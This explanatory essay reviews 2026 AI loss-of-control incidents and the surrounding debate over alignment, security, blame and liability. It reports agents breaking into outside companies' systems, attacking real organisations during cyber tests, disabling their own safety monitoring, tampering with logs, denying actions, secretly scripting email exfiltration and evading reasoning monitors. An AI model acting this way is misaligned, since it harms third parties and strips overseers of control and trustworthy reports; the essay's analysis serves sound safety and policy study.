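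Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley who has long warned about losing control of AI, told a conference in India in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events", as reported in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. He gave most weight to the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems and said that something similar could easily happen in financial markets. His account of the facts is accurate, but OpenAI regained control, whereas he asked AI developers how people could keep power forever over something stronger than themselves. The July incident bears on that question only indirectly, because OpenAI was still much the stronger party once it was paying attention.

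### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each case, Anthropic had given Claude an exercise to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network, and had told it that it had no internet access. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the exercises.

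Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application, but stopped after identifying it as a real business. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

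In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its search had missed. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that month that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, rather than leaving a connection open by accident.

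More cases emerged at OpenAI almost every fortnight. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by its agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, and OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). On 17 September the company described six incidents under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). A week later it paused much of its work with its most capable models. By then it had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). On 16 October it described four more incidents, including two that it rated as critical but had taken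 months to discover (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

Two later cases bear more directly on loss of control. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of them then denied doing so. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI isn't sure of the cause, but thinks it may be how it trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads.

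California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company lost control of agents during tests at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Bonta's office attributes the figure of 80 to OpenAI. No court has yet tested the allegations, and OpenAI replied that every major AI company has the same problem, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported. The total is hard to interpret without a description of all 80 cases, because an agent that reaches a forbidden website and an agent that takes over a company's servers could each count as one.

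### How often does this happen?

Anthropic published the number of test runs it searched, so we can roughly estimate how often its incidents occurred. It found three in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000. With only three cases, the estimate is very uncertain. If the incidents were independent, a 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000. At the estimated rate, ten million similar runs would produce about 200 incidents, with the interval giving a range of about 40 to 600.

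The incidents were probably not independent, since they all happened in exercises built by the same firm, so the interval understates the true uncertainty. The estimate also depends on whether one counts incidents or runs. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, so the three incidents involved six runs. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to hacking. It found no further incidents as serious as the four it already knew about.

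| Cases counted | Records searched | Cases per 100,000 | Cases in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | 2.1 | About 210 |
| 6 runs | The same 141,006 runs | 4.3 | About 430 |
| 7 runs, including the January case | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 0.0015 | About 0.15 |

The last row is thousands of times lower than the others because Claude had no opportunity to attack anybody in most of those transcripts. The rate depends on both how often an opportunity arises and how often the model takes it. If an opportunity arose in one run out of 40,000 and the model took it eight times out of ten, the overall rate would be 2 per 100,000. That would look reassuring even though the model behaved terribly.

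Anthropic's later experiments suggest that something like this happened. Its researchers built a simulated exercise that models could complete only by attacking systems outside it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The low rate in the original tests is therefore due more to how rarely evaluators leave outside systems accessible than to how the models behave when they can reach them.

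Ordinary users should see far fewer incidents per run, because they don't usually ask an agent to attack a computer network and the models they use come with safeguards that the tests left out. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A hundredfold reduction would cut Anthropic's 200 incidents in ten million runs to two, but this is only an illustration because the two companies were measuring different things.

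Tests may also make models look safer than they are, because models sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model before it, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. But in research that OpenAI described on 3 December, models that reasoned more about how developers were assessing them obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*. OpenAI also acknowledged that its attempts to provoke bad behaviour can't show how often it occurs in practice.

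Incidents also happen outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most occurred during real use. Most came from Anthropic's own accounts of its models, so they probably reflect which companies publish their failures as much as which models fail.

### Alignment failure or security failure?

Safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as alignment failures, while security practitioners have mostly blamed a lack of basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan described both views in September. On the alignment view, agents will learn to reason covertly and become harder to keep aligned, so incidents will become more common and more damaging as capabilities grow. On the security view, the companies were careless with dangerous software, and the incidents should largely stop when they take the precautions that security teams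 already know about.

A lot of evidence supports the security view. OpenAI dismissed an alarm in June and restarted the tests in July without understanding the message board. Claude's connection was open, so it did not have to break out of anything, and it got into its targets through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concluded that the fault lay in how companies procure and run their tests, rather than in four separate failures by models. In July, Anthropic similarly described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.

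In its July report, Anthropic accepted that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers tested it. They restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited what it could see to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

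The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but it interpreted the same evidence differently when the correct interpretation would have meant giving up on the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It calls the other problem recklessness, meaning that a model keeps trying to complete its task even when this could cause harm.

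Neither fault requires a model to have plans of its own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI has accepted that its agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

The break-in at Hugging Face required both a flawed sandbox and misconduct by the models, so neither failure alone caused it. The dispute is about which failure will be easier to prevent as agents improve.

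One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. The argument for alarm is that companies learned about these agents because the agents were clumsy. If a later generation has the same faults and more skill, the company may not receive an alert like the one OpenAI received on 19 July. Later agents may not have the same faults, since the fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulated exercise suggests that training can reduce them. But 30% is still far from safe, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

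### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two camps. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI failed to protect its systems adequately, and they think known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they don't think thirty-year-old security practices will be enough, because agents will keep getting more capable and developers will need new ways to contain and monitor them. They are cautiously optimistic that these methods can keep pace if companies invest enough, and they expect an extra dollar to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do.

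They concede that parts of their original essay were wrong. They had focused on the risks of deploying AI widely and paid too little attention to what could go wrong while a company was still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking in particular, because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

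These concessions matter to their wider argument because the commercial incentives they expected to keep companies careful are much weaker for an unreleased prototype, which has no customers.

They think other claims have held up, above all what they call the continuity hypothesis. On this view, dangerous behaviour appears first in mild forms, which gives people time to respond. They argue that the behaviour of "rogue" agents came to light and was widely publicised while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and that society reacted fiercely to fairly small harms.

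The record since July supports this only in part. The harms were small, and the public reacted. But agents used the message board for about two months before OpenAI's leaders understood what it was, outsiders revealed the posts on the German wiki, and Anthropic took seven months to find the January incident. In each case the agents left plenty of traces that nobody was reading. Early warnings are useful only if someone notices them early, and the companies did badly at that. Kapoor and Narayanan published their essay before the October disclosure. One agent's denial shows that investigators can't rely on what an agent tells them, though it doesn't show that agents are good at covering their tracks.

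Their preference for control over alignment has a related problem, because some controls work only if the model reasons honestly. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The software would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. OpenAI reported that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring. Anthropic's new live monitors did better, reliably catching the behaviour, and the filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents. The middle position therefore looks strongest for controls that still work when what a model says about itself is wrong.

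Unlike many safety researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan don't regard a rogue agent as inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify particular dangers and build defences against each. They put hacking first, because agents can carry it out by themselves, and also mention biological risks and military AI. This approach is sensible for dangers that people can list in advance, but it helps less with those nobody has thought of. OpenAI's staff, for example, did not expect their agents to build a message board out of a service for software packages.

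### Evidence that would separate the readings

The clearest support for the alignment view would be an agent that keeps pursuing a goal after its task has ended. So far, nearly all the agents whose motives investigators have examined were trying to finish a developer's task by means the developer would have forbidden. The email scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November are a possible exception, but the agent never used them and OpenAI doesn't know why it wrote them. Researchers could test this better by giving an agent a new task and checking whether it kept working towards the old one.

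Investigators would also have to distinguish agents that keep a goal across runs from agents that use files left by earlier ones. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used what earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. No single agent needed a plan that outlasted its own run, because later agents could use the shared files. This is a security problem, since a developer can fix it by deleting the files, though from the outside it would have looked like one determined intruder.

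Resistance to shutdown would be more alarming than a break-in, because the strict definition of losing control depends on whether people can regain it. OpenAI's agents have already weakened monitoring while working on tasks. If they did so because the monitoring got in the way, removing the obstacle or penalising the behaviour might be enough to stop it. Continued disabling of monitors that did not interfere with the agents' work, particularly when they expected nobody to notice, would be hard to explain on the security view.

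If an agent broke out of serious containment, that would count against both the security view and Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism. The July incident doesn't qualify, because OpenAI had missed several warnings, although the agents did find previously unknown weaknesses in the software. On 20 September, less than a month after OpenAI published its plan to strengthen its restrictions, an agent in a training run got past them again. That is a bad sign, but the company may not have finished the work. A stronger test would be whether a capable agent can reach the internet through several independent barriers that are all being monitored.

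It is harder to show that repairs to the tests have worked than that they have failed. Suppose Anthropic repairs its tests and reviews another 141,006 comparable runs without finding an incident. At the old rate, it would have expected three, and the chance of finding none would be about 5%. But if the true rate had been at the bottom of the interval, 0.4 per 100,000, finding none would be more likely than not even if the repairs had achieved nothing. To be confident that the repairs worked, Anthropic would need several times as many runs and would have to search them better than before.

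METR wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people, whether separate copies colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wants to know whether particular training runs taught the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, compared with the six days its staff and Redwood's spent at OpenAI.

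Outsiders may soon be able to study OpenAI's models more closely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations access to its internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will investigate whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

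## Does talk of losing control distract from other harms and shield the companies?

Critics say that talk of losing control of AI draws attention away from the harms AI already does, shifts blame from companies to machines, and helps the companies make money. Any one of these charges could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Does the fear crowd out present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", which *Big bang, low bar*, a peer-reviewed reply, quotes and disputes. Existential risks are threats to humanity's survival, and losing control of AI is the one people discuss most. The British House of Lords has taken a similar position to *Nature*'s. According to *How could the United Nations Global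 Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

The fullest early argument came from the philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), written the same month that the heads of the AI companies signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, they accepted that extinction would be terrible but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. If the signatories thought the danger was further off, then inequality and the abuse of AI by governments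 and corporations should come first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan also doubted that a society unwilling to deal with present harms would do better with future ones.

Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2023 an AI agent breaking into a company was only a prediction, but in July 2026 Hugging Face was cleaning up after hundreds of such agents. Agents that exceed their instructions are now a present harm, although extinction still is not. The last point, about building institutions on today's problems, has held up better, because a government that can make companies report a biased hiring system has some practice at making them report a runaway agent.

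Researchers can test whether alarm about AI's future makes people care less about its present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with an opening paragraph, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated the various risks.

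The frightening headlines slightly raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines, first measurement | Effect in the June 2024 repeat |
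|---|---|---|
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February 2024) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May 2024) | +0.07 |
| The size of their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May 2024) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that some striking results will occur by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly different from zero, and it goes against the distraction claim. The fall of 0.42 supports the claim, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in June. The June figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for that question, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, but a drop of about a tenth of a point could have gone undetected.

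People in every group were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. This fits a later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents. They reported that concern about AI rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action. The researchers come from advocacy and campaigning organisations, which have a practical interest in knowing which messages work. Extinction warnings that have so little effect on people are unlikely to distract them from other harms.

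But the critics were mostly worried about governments, and a rating scale is a bad model of a government. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings on AI has to divide them. Suppose alarm about losing control takes up eight hearings. If the committee still holds ten, there are eight fewer on present harms. If the alarm persuades parliament to hold twenty, there are two more. The experiments can't show which would happen, and they covered only two rich countries, whose residents may not bear the worst of AI's present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was careful too, saying in the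 University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Testing whether talk of losing control affects budgets and laws would require comparing what governments did before and after a surge of alarm, and ruling out other causes. That would be hard because the 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT, which drew attention to every kind of AI risk at once.

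Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, offers one of the few concrete cases. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that fear of the machine leads lawmakers to the wrong remedies. The day after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks a kill switch addresses the problem of an overly powerful machine, when the problem in July was a company that had disabled its own safeguards and exposed someone else to the consequences. She wants audits of how companies contain and test their models, security standards for tests that involve hacking, and rules about who pays. She adds that bad rules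 are hard to remove once companies have built their compliance around them, as with cookie notices on websites.

Klonick is right that a kill switch would have done nothing while OpenAI did not know its agents were loose. It would have been of some use afterwards, since the company took days to shut down every copy of the model. The bill would also make companies report safety incidents, which is on her own list. So here the frightening version of the story led to proposals for one remedy she dislikes and one she wants.

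As far as anyone has measured, therefore, talk of losing control does not distract the public from other harms. Whether it distracts governments is untested. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, suggests that talk of existential risk is most likely to distract people when it is abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist, and openly plays down current harms. A warning about agents that companies are already running has none of those features.

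### Does it move the blame from the company to the machine?

Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist at York University in Canada who studies AI and migration, argues that companies change how they describe AI to suit the harm. When a harm is spectacular, she told The Indian Express, the company presents the system as autonomous and surprising, and itself as the "concerned steward". When a harm is mundane, the company presents the system as a mere tool that somebody misused. For instance, if a welfare office relies on an AI model and wrongly stops a family's payments, the developer can say that the officials ignored the documentation. Molnar calls this "responsibility laundering". It works because many parties handle a complex system, from the developer to the user, and each can blame another until nobody seems responsible enough to pay.

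Klonick argues that OpenAI's announcement described the company's own failure in a tone of awe. In her reading, it mentions no negligence or misconfigured test environment, only models so relentless that they got out. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she writes. OpenAI even enrolled Hugging Face in a programme that gives trusted customers access to its models' defensive skills. Klonick doesn't think the company staged anything.

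Describing AI systems as if they acted on their own helps shield the companies. Brookings, an American research institute, points out that responsibility looks less clear when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, blames OpenAI for encouraging the idea that the models were the main actors in July. The writer and Cambridge researcher Eryk Salvaggio objects to words such as "scheming", "deceptive" and "rogue" because they assume an intention that the behaviour may not show. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he lists what OpenAI's staff chose to do: they switched off the safeguards, set tasks that no model had ever solved, and did not watch what happened. He argues that accounts leaving out these decisions describe a "system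 from nowhere".

Salvaggio also objects to the head count. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same internal model, so reports of 1,200 agents wrongly suggest a crowd of independent plotters, and the 700 attackers did not make anything like 700 separate decisions to attack. This correction is useful but only partly reassuring, because a flaw in one model appears in every copy of it, which is a reason to expect many failures at once.

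His account is also incomplete. "OpenAI ran a hacking model without safeguards on impossible tasks" is true and puts the blame in the right place, but it gives no reason to expect an attack on a different company. It also omits something a safety team needs to know, which is that some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking outside systems went beyond the task, then carried on. The case for worrying doesn't depend on intention either, since the coffee-fetching machine resists the off switch without wanting anything in the ordinary sense.

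*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, which caused great excitement and failed partly because of researchers' bias. The paper concludes that much of the work on scheming was not rigorous enough to support strong claims "either way". That judgement predates the incidents of 2026, but it still applies to confident claims about what the agents intended, or that they could not intend anything.

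Some critics overstate the opposite case. Alberto Garzón, a former Spanish government minister, maintains that AI's internal objectives are all "programmed in advance" and concludes in *Have we lost control over AI?* (2026) that whoever deployed the system is responsible. His conclusion is sound, but it doesn't follow from that premise, which is false. Developers train models and then discover, sometimes late, what they have trained. A company that cannot predict how its product will behave is no less responsible for releasing it, and arguably more so.

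None of these critics tests whether readers blame a company less after reading "the model escaped" than after reading "the company left it a way out", though the experiment would be easy. Events after July suggest that people still held the company responsible. Klonick quotes Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, calling the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and other security professionals were harsher. When California sued OpenAI in November, the attorney general accused the company of losing control.

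So the wording does hide human decisions, but there is little sign that it has protected OpenAI. Molnar's charge is probably stronger for everyday harms. The family whose payments stopped gets no headlines, and the company can call its system a mere tool without mentioning loss of control.

### Who pays when an agent does damage during a test?

A change in the law could make the argument about words matter less. Kapoor and Narayanan want legislation to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. According to The Indian Express, their proposal would make a company liable for harm it did not intend, during development and evaluation as well as after release. Liability for breaking basic safety rules would give companies a reason to spend money on controlling their agents.

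Including the testing stage is important because customers cannot punish a company for an unreleased prototype. Klonick notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover what developers do internally, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. A year earlier, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), one of whom worked at Hugging Face, had warned in *Catastrophic Liability* that developing the most capable models could itself endanger society, and that secrecy at the companies makes it hard to establish who is liable for the harm.

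Liability could give a company a reason to prevent harm, but the incentive could fail if victims don't notice the harm. Suppose a secure test environment costs $2 million and would prevent break-ins that do $10 million of damage to outsiders. A company with no liability saves $2 million by skipping it. A company that must pay for all the damage saves $8 million by building it. But if victims notice only one break-in in ten, the company expects to pay only $1 million in damages, so skipping the secure environment is cheaper again.

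Some victims fail to notice break-ins, as Anthropic found when it contacted organisations that its models had broken into. Liability for testing would therefore need to come with a duty to report incidents, and reporting is patchy. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the European Union's AI Office about the July break-in, but recent assessments suggest that American state laws may be poorly equipped to deal with such incidents.

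The proposal also leaves open how much a victim would have to prove. In most American cases the victim must show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable precautions. That is difficult when the evidence consists of billions of log entries on the defendant's servers. Tech Policy Press has published an argument for treating advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity instead. Courts have long treated blasting with explosives as one, and the person who sets off the charge pays for the damage however careful he was. Safety rules of the kind Kapoor and Narayanan have in mind would give companies a clearer standard to meet, but they still have to be written.

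Under strict liability of this sort, awed corporate apologies also work against the companies that make them. A company that insists no one could have foreseen or contained its model is giving a strong argument for treating the model like dynamite.

### Do warnings about losing control sell AI?

*Nature*'s editorial argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. In the extract published by the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social consequences, the institute's director, Amba Kak, adds that open letters from industry leaders draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". Molnar likewise argues that if only the builders can understand a technology, only they can say what its risks are. She compares them to tobacco and pharmaceutical companies, whose regulators have also depended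 on the industry's knowledge. Lazar and colleagues worried about the resulting rules, since the executives who asked for protection from rogue AI proposed measures that would strengthen their own position.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises them. A warning that a system could overpower humanity is also a claim about how capable the system is. Klonick sees the same pattern in OpenAI's account of what happened in July, published as the company was preparing to go public.

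Garzón points out that AI companies' valuations have risen sharply during years of doom-laden announcements. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation for a similar pattern, in which ChatGPT drew investment into AI and faster development then gave people more to worry about. Investors can also see that the products are improving. Nobody can tell how much the warnings add to valuations without comparing companies that issue them with companies that don't.

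A reputation for dangerous power also costs companies money. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public sale, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. A marketing campaign would be unlikely to aim for these results. Klonick cites both as signs that intervention was already likely. Favourable regulation remains a plausible motive, though. According to reporters' notes quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was open to mandatory testing before release when he visited Congress that summer, with the caveat that the "right version matters a lot".

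Stuart Russell disputes the charge that warnings about losing control serve commercial interests. He told NDTV that Turing expected machines to take control in 1951, when there were no technology companies to own shares in, and that Altman was warning of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Turing's prediction shows that the worry did not begin as a sales pitch, though it doesn't explain why companies repeat it now. Altman is a weaker example than Russell suggests, because he co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, partly on the strength of that same warning.

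The charge concerns motives, but a company that profits from fear of AI can still be right about the danger. Its financial interest makes its word less reliable, so its claims should be checked against independent evidence. Some exists for the July break-in. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, attributed it to an autonomous agent system and went to law enforcement, five days before OpenAI admitted anything. The outside investigation that followed is weaker support than it could have been, because OpenAI chose which week the investigators would examine. That choice is the strongest evidence for Molnar's complaint about authority, which doesn't depend on anyone exaggerating, because a company can shape what the public knows about a real danger by deciding who gets to investigate it.

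### What the employees' letter shows

Russell's other evidence is a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published a week after OpenAI's admission. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all at companies building the most capable models, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to help create the means to slow it deliberately. Russell thinks people should take them at their word.

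A handful of executives could agree on a convenient story, but it would be much harder to get more than a thousand researchers and engineers to do the same, and some of them have seen models that the public has not. Even Garzón, who thinks the alarm feeds an investment bubble, believes the engineers are sincere.

Signing was easy, however. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter. OpenAI endorsed it in a company statement and, according to the same notes from Congress, took part in the "language". Nobody who signed was defying an employer, and many probably own shares whose value depends on the company's success. Suppose that nine in ten employees who truly fear losing control would sign such a letter, and that six in ten who don't would also sign because their bosses and colleagues had. A reader who began at even odds should be only 60% confident that a given signatory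 truly fears losing control.

Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincere fear. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly about the danger, but few others have done so. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A pause is expensive, but a company whose agents have just broken into another business has reasons to pause that are unrelated to extinction.

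The signatories can also be sincere and wrong. Engineers who think AI will never amount to much are unlikely to join a company trying to build the most powerful version of it, so the signatories were not a neutral sample. The letter also says less than its admirers suggest. It concerns what may happen as AI does more of the work of developing AI, and it asks for the option to slow down in case it is needed. An engineer who believes that today's agents pose no threat to anyone's control could consistently have signed it.

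## How do design and deployment choices change the risk?

The case against the sceptics starts with the fact that the same agent can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. People decide what kind of system to build, what to reward it for, how much it may do on its own, who may use it and what it may access. Each decision adds or removes ways the system could do damage, and people make most of these decisions before the system does anything.

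### What developers decide

One design choice that affects the risk is how many different things a system can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does nothing else and doesn't act on its own. A robotic lawn mower works alone but can only mow. Casper and colleagues consider both easy to control. They would consider the loss-of-control risk negligible even for a self-driving car that drove better than any person, because it could only drive. Systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to control.

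The scheme comes from *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The two documents are therefore not independent support for each other, and both rely on examples rather than measurements.

An AI system's autonomy is different from the number of tools it has. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme that grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator, who commands each small task, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who only watches. An agent that can only rename files has a lot of autonomy if it never asks first, even though it can do very little. An agent that can send money and edit code has little autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask. The same model could do either job, so whoever builds the product decides how autonomous it is.

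Developers also choose what to reward in training, and they can get this wrong without noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making them more accurate. Nobody has established which training, if any, taught OpenAI's agents to pursue a score by entering another company's servers.

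Risk also depends on who gets the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and alter it. This spreads power more widely and lets outsiders study the model, but it also lets users switch off outside safeguards such as content filters, and the developer can't recall the files. Adding knowledge that was left out of training is harder. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering text about biological hazards out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as methods applied after training did. Developers who publish weights give up control of almost every later decision, so their choice of training data matters more than usual.

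Giving a model tools can change how it behaves as well as what it can do. Casper and colleagues report that a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests as an agent than as a chatbot. A company that tests only the chatbot may therefore learn little about how the agent will behave.

### Criticality, access and permissions

Whoever deploys an AI system decides where it works. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that affect the risk of losing control. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI interacts with, such as an electricity grid or a payments network. Access covers the resources and channels through which the AI can affect the world, such as an internet connection, cloud computing or software it can call on. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take, such as running code, moving money or opening accounts.

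Access determines what an AI system can reach, and permissions determine what it is allowed to do there. In an example from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, one system can reach a social media site and read the posts but has no permission to publish. Another has permission to publish but no connection to the site, so it can't publish until somebody adds one. The playbook's framework is very similar to the one in Bengio's report, to which the playbook's lead author also contributed.

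How high the stakes are depends on the task as much as the customer. An army could use the same model to scan and transliterate old documents or to run a targeting system, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* treats only the targeting system as high-stakes. A malfunction is no more likely there, but its consequences are worse. High-stakes settings also tend to be complex and leave people little time to respond, so one failure can set off others before anyone steps in. The playbook would rule out some deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, regardless of their benefits.

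The playbook also recommends least privilege, an old rule of computer security that a system should have only the authority its task requires. In July 2025, according to Casper and colleagues, an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. An agent with permission to read the code and propose changes, but not to delete anything, could not have done that by ordinary means. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the same kind of restriction, so the sceptics and their critics agree on this point, but they disagree about whether such limits will hold. The playbook warns that a much more capable system might persuade its users to grant it more authority, or find a way around the limits.

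### One model in two places

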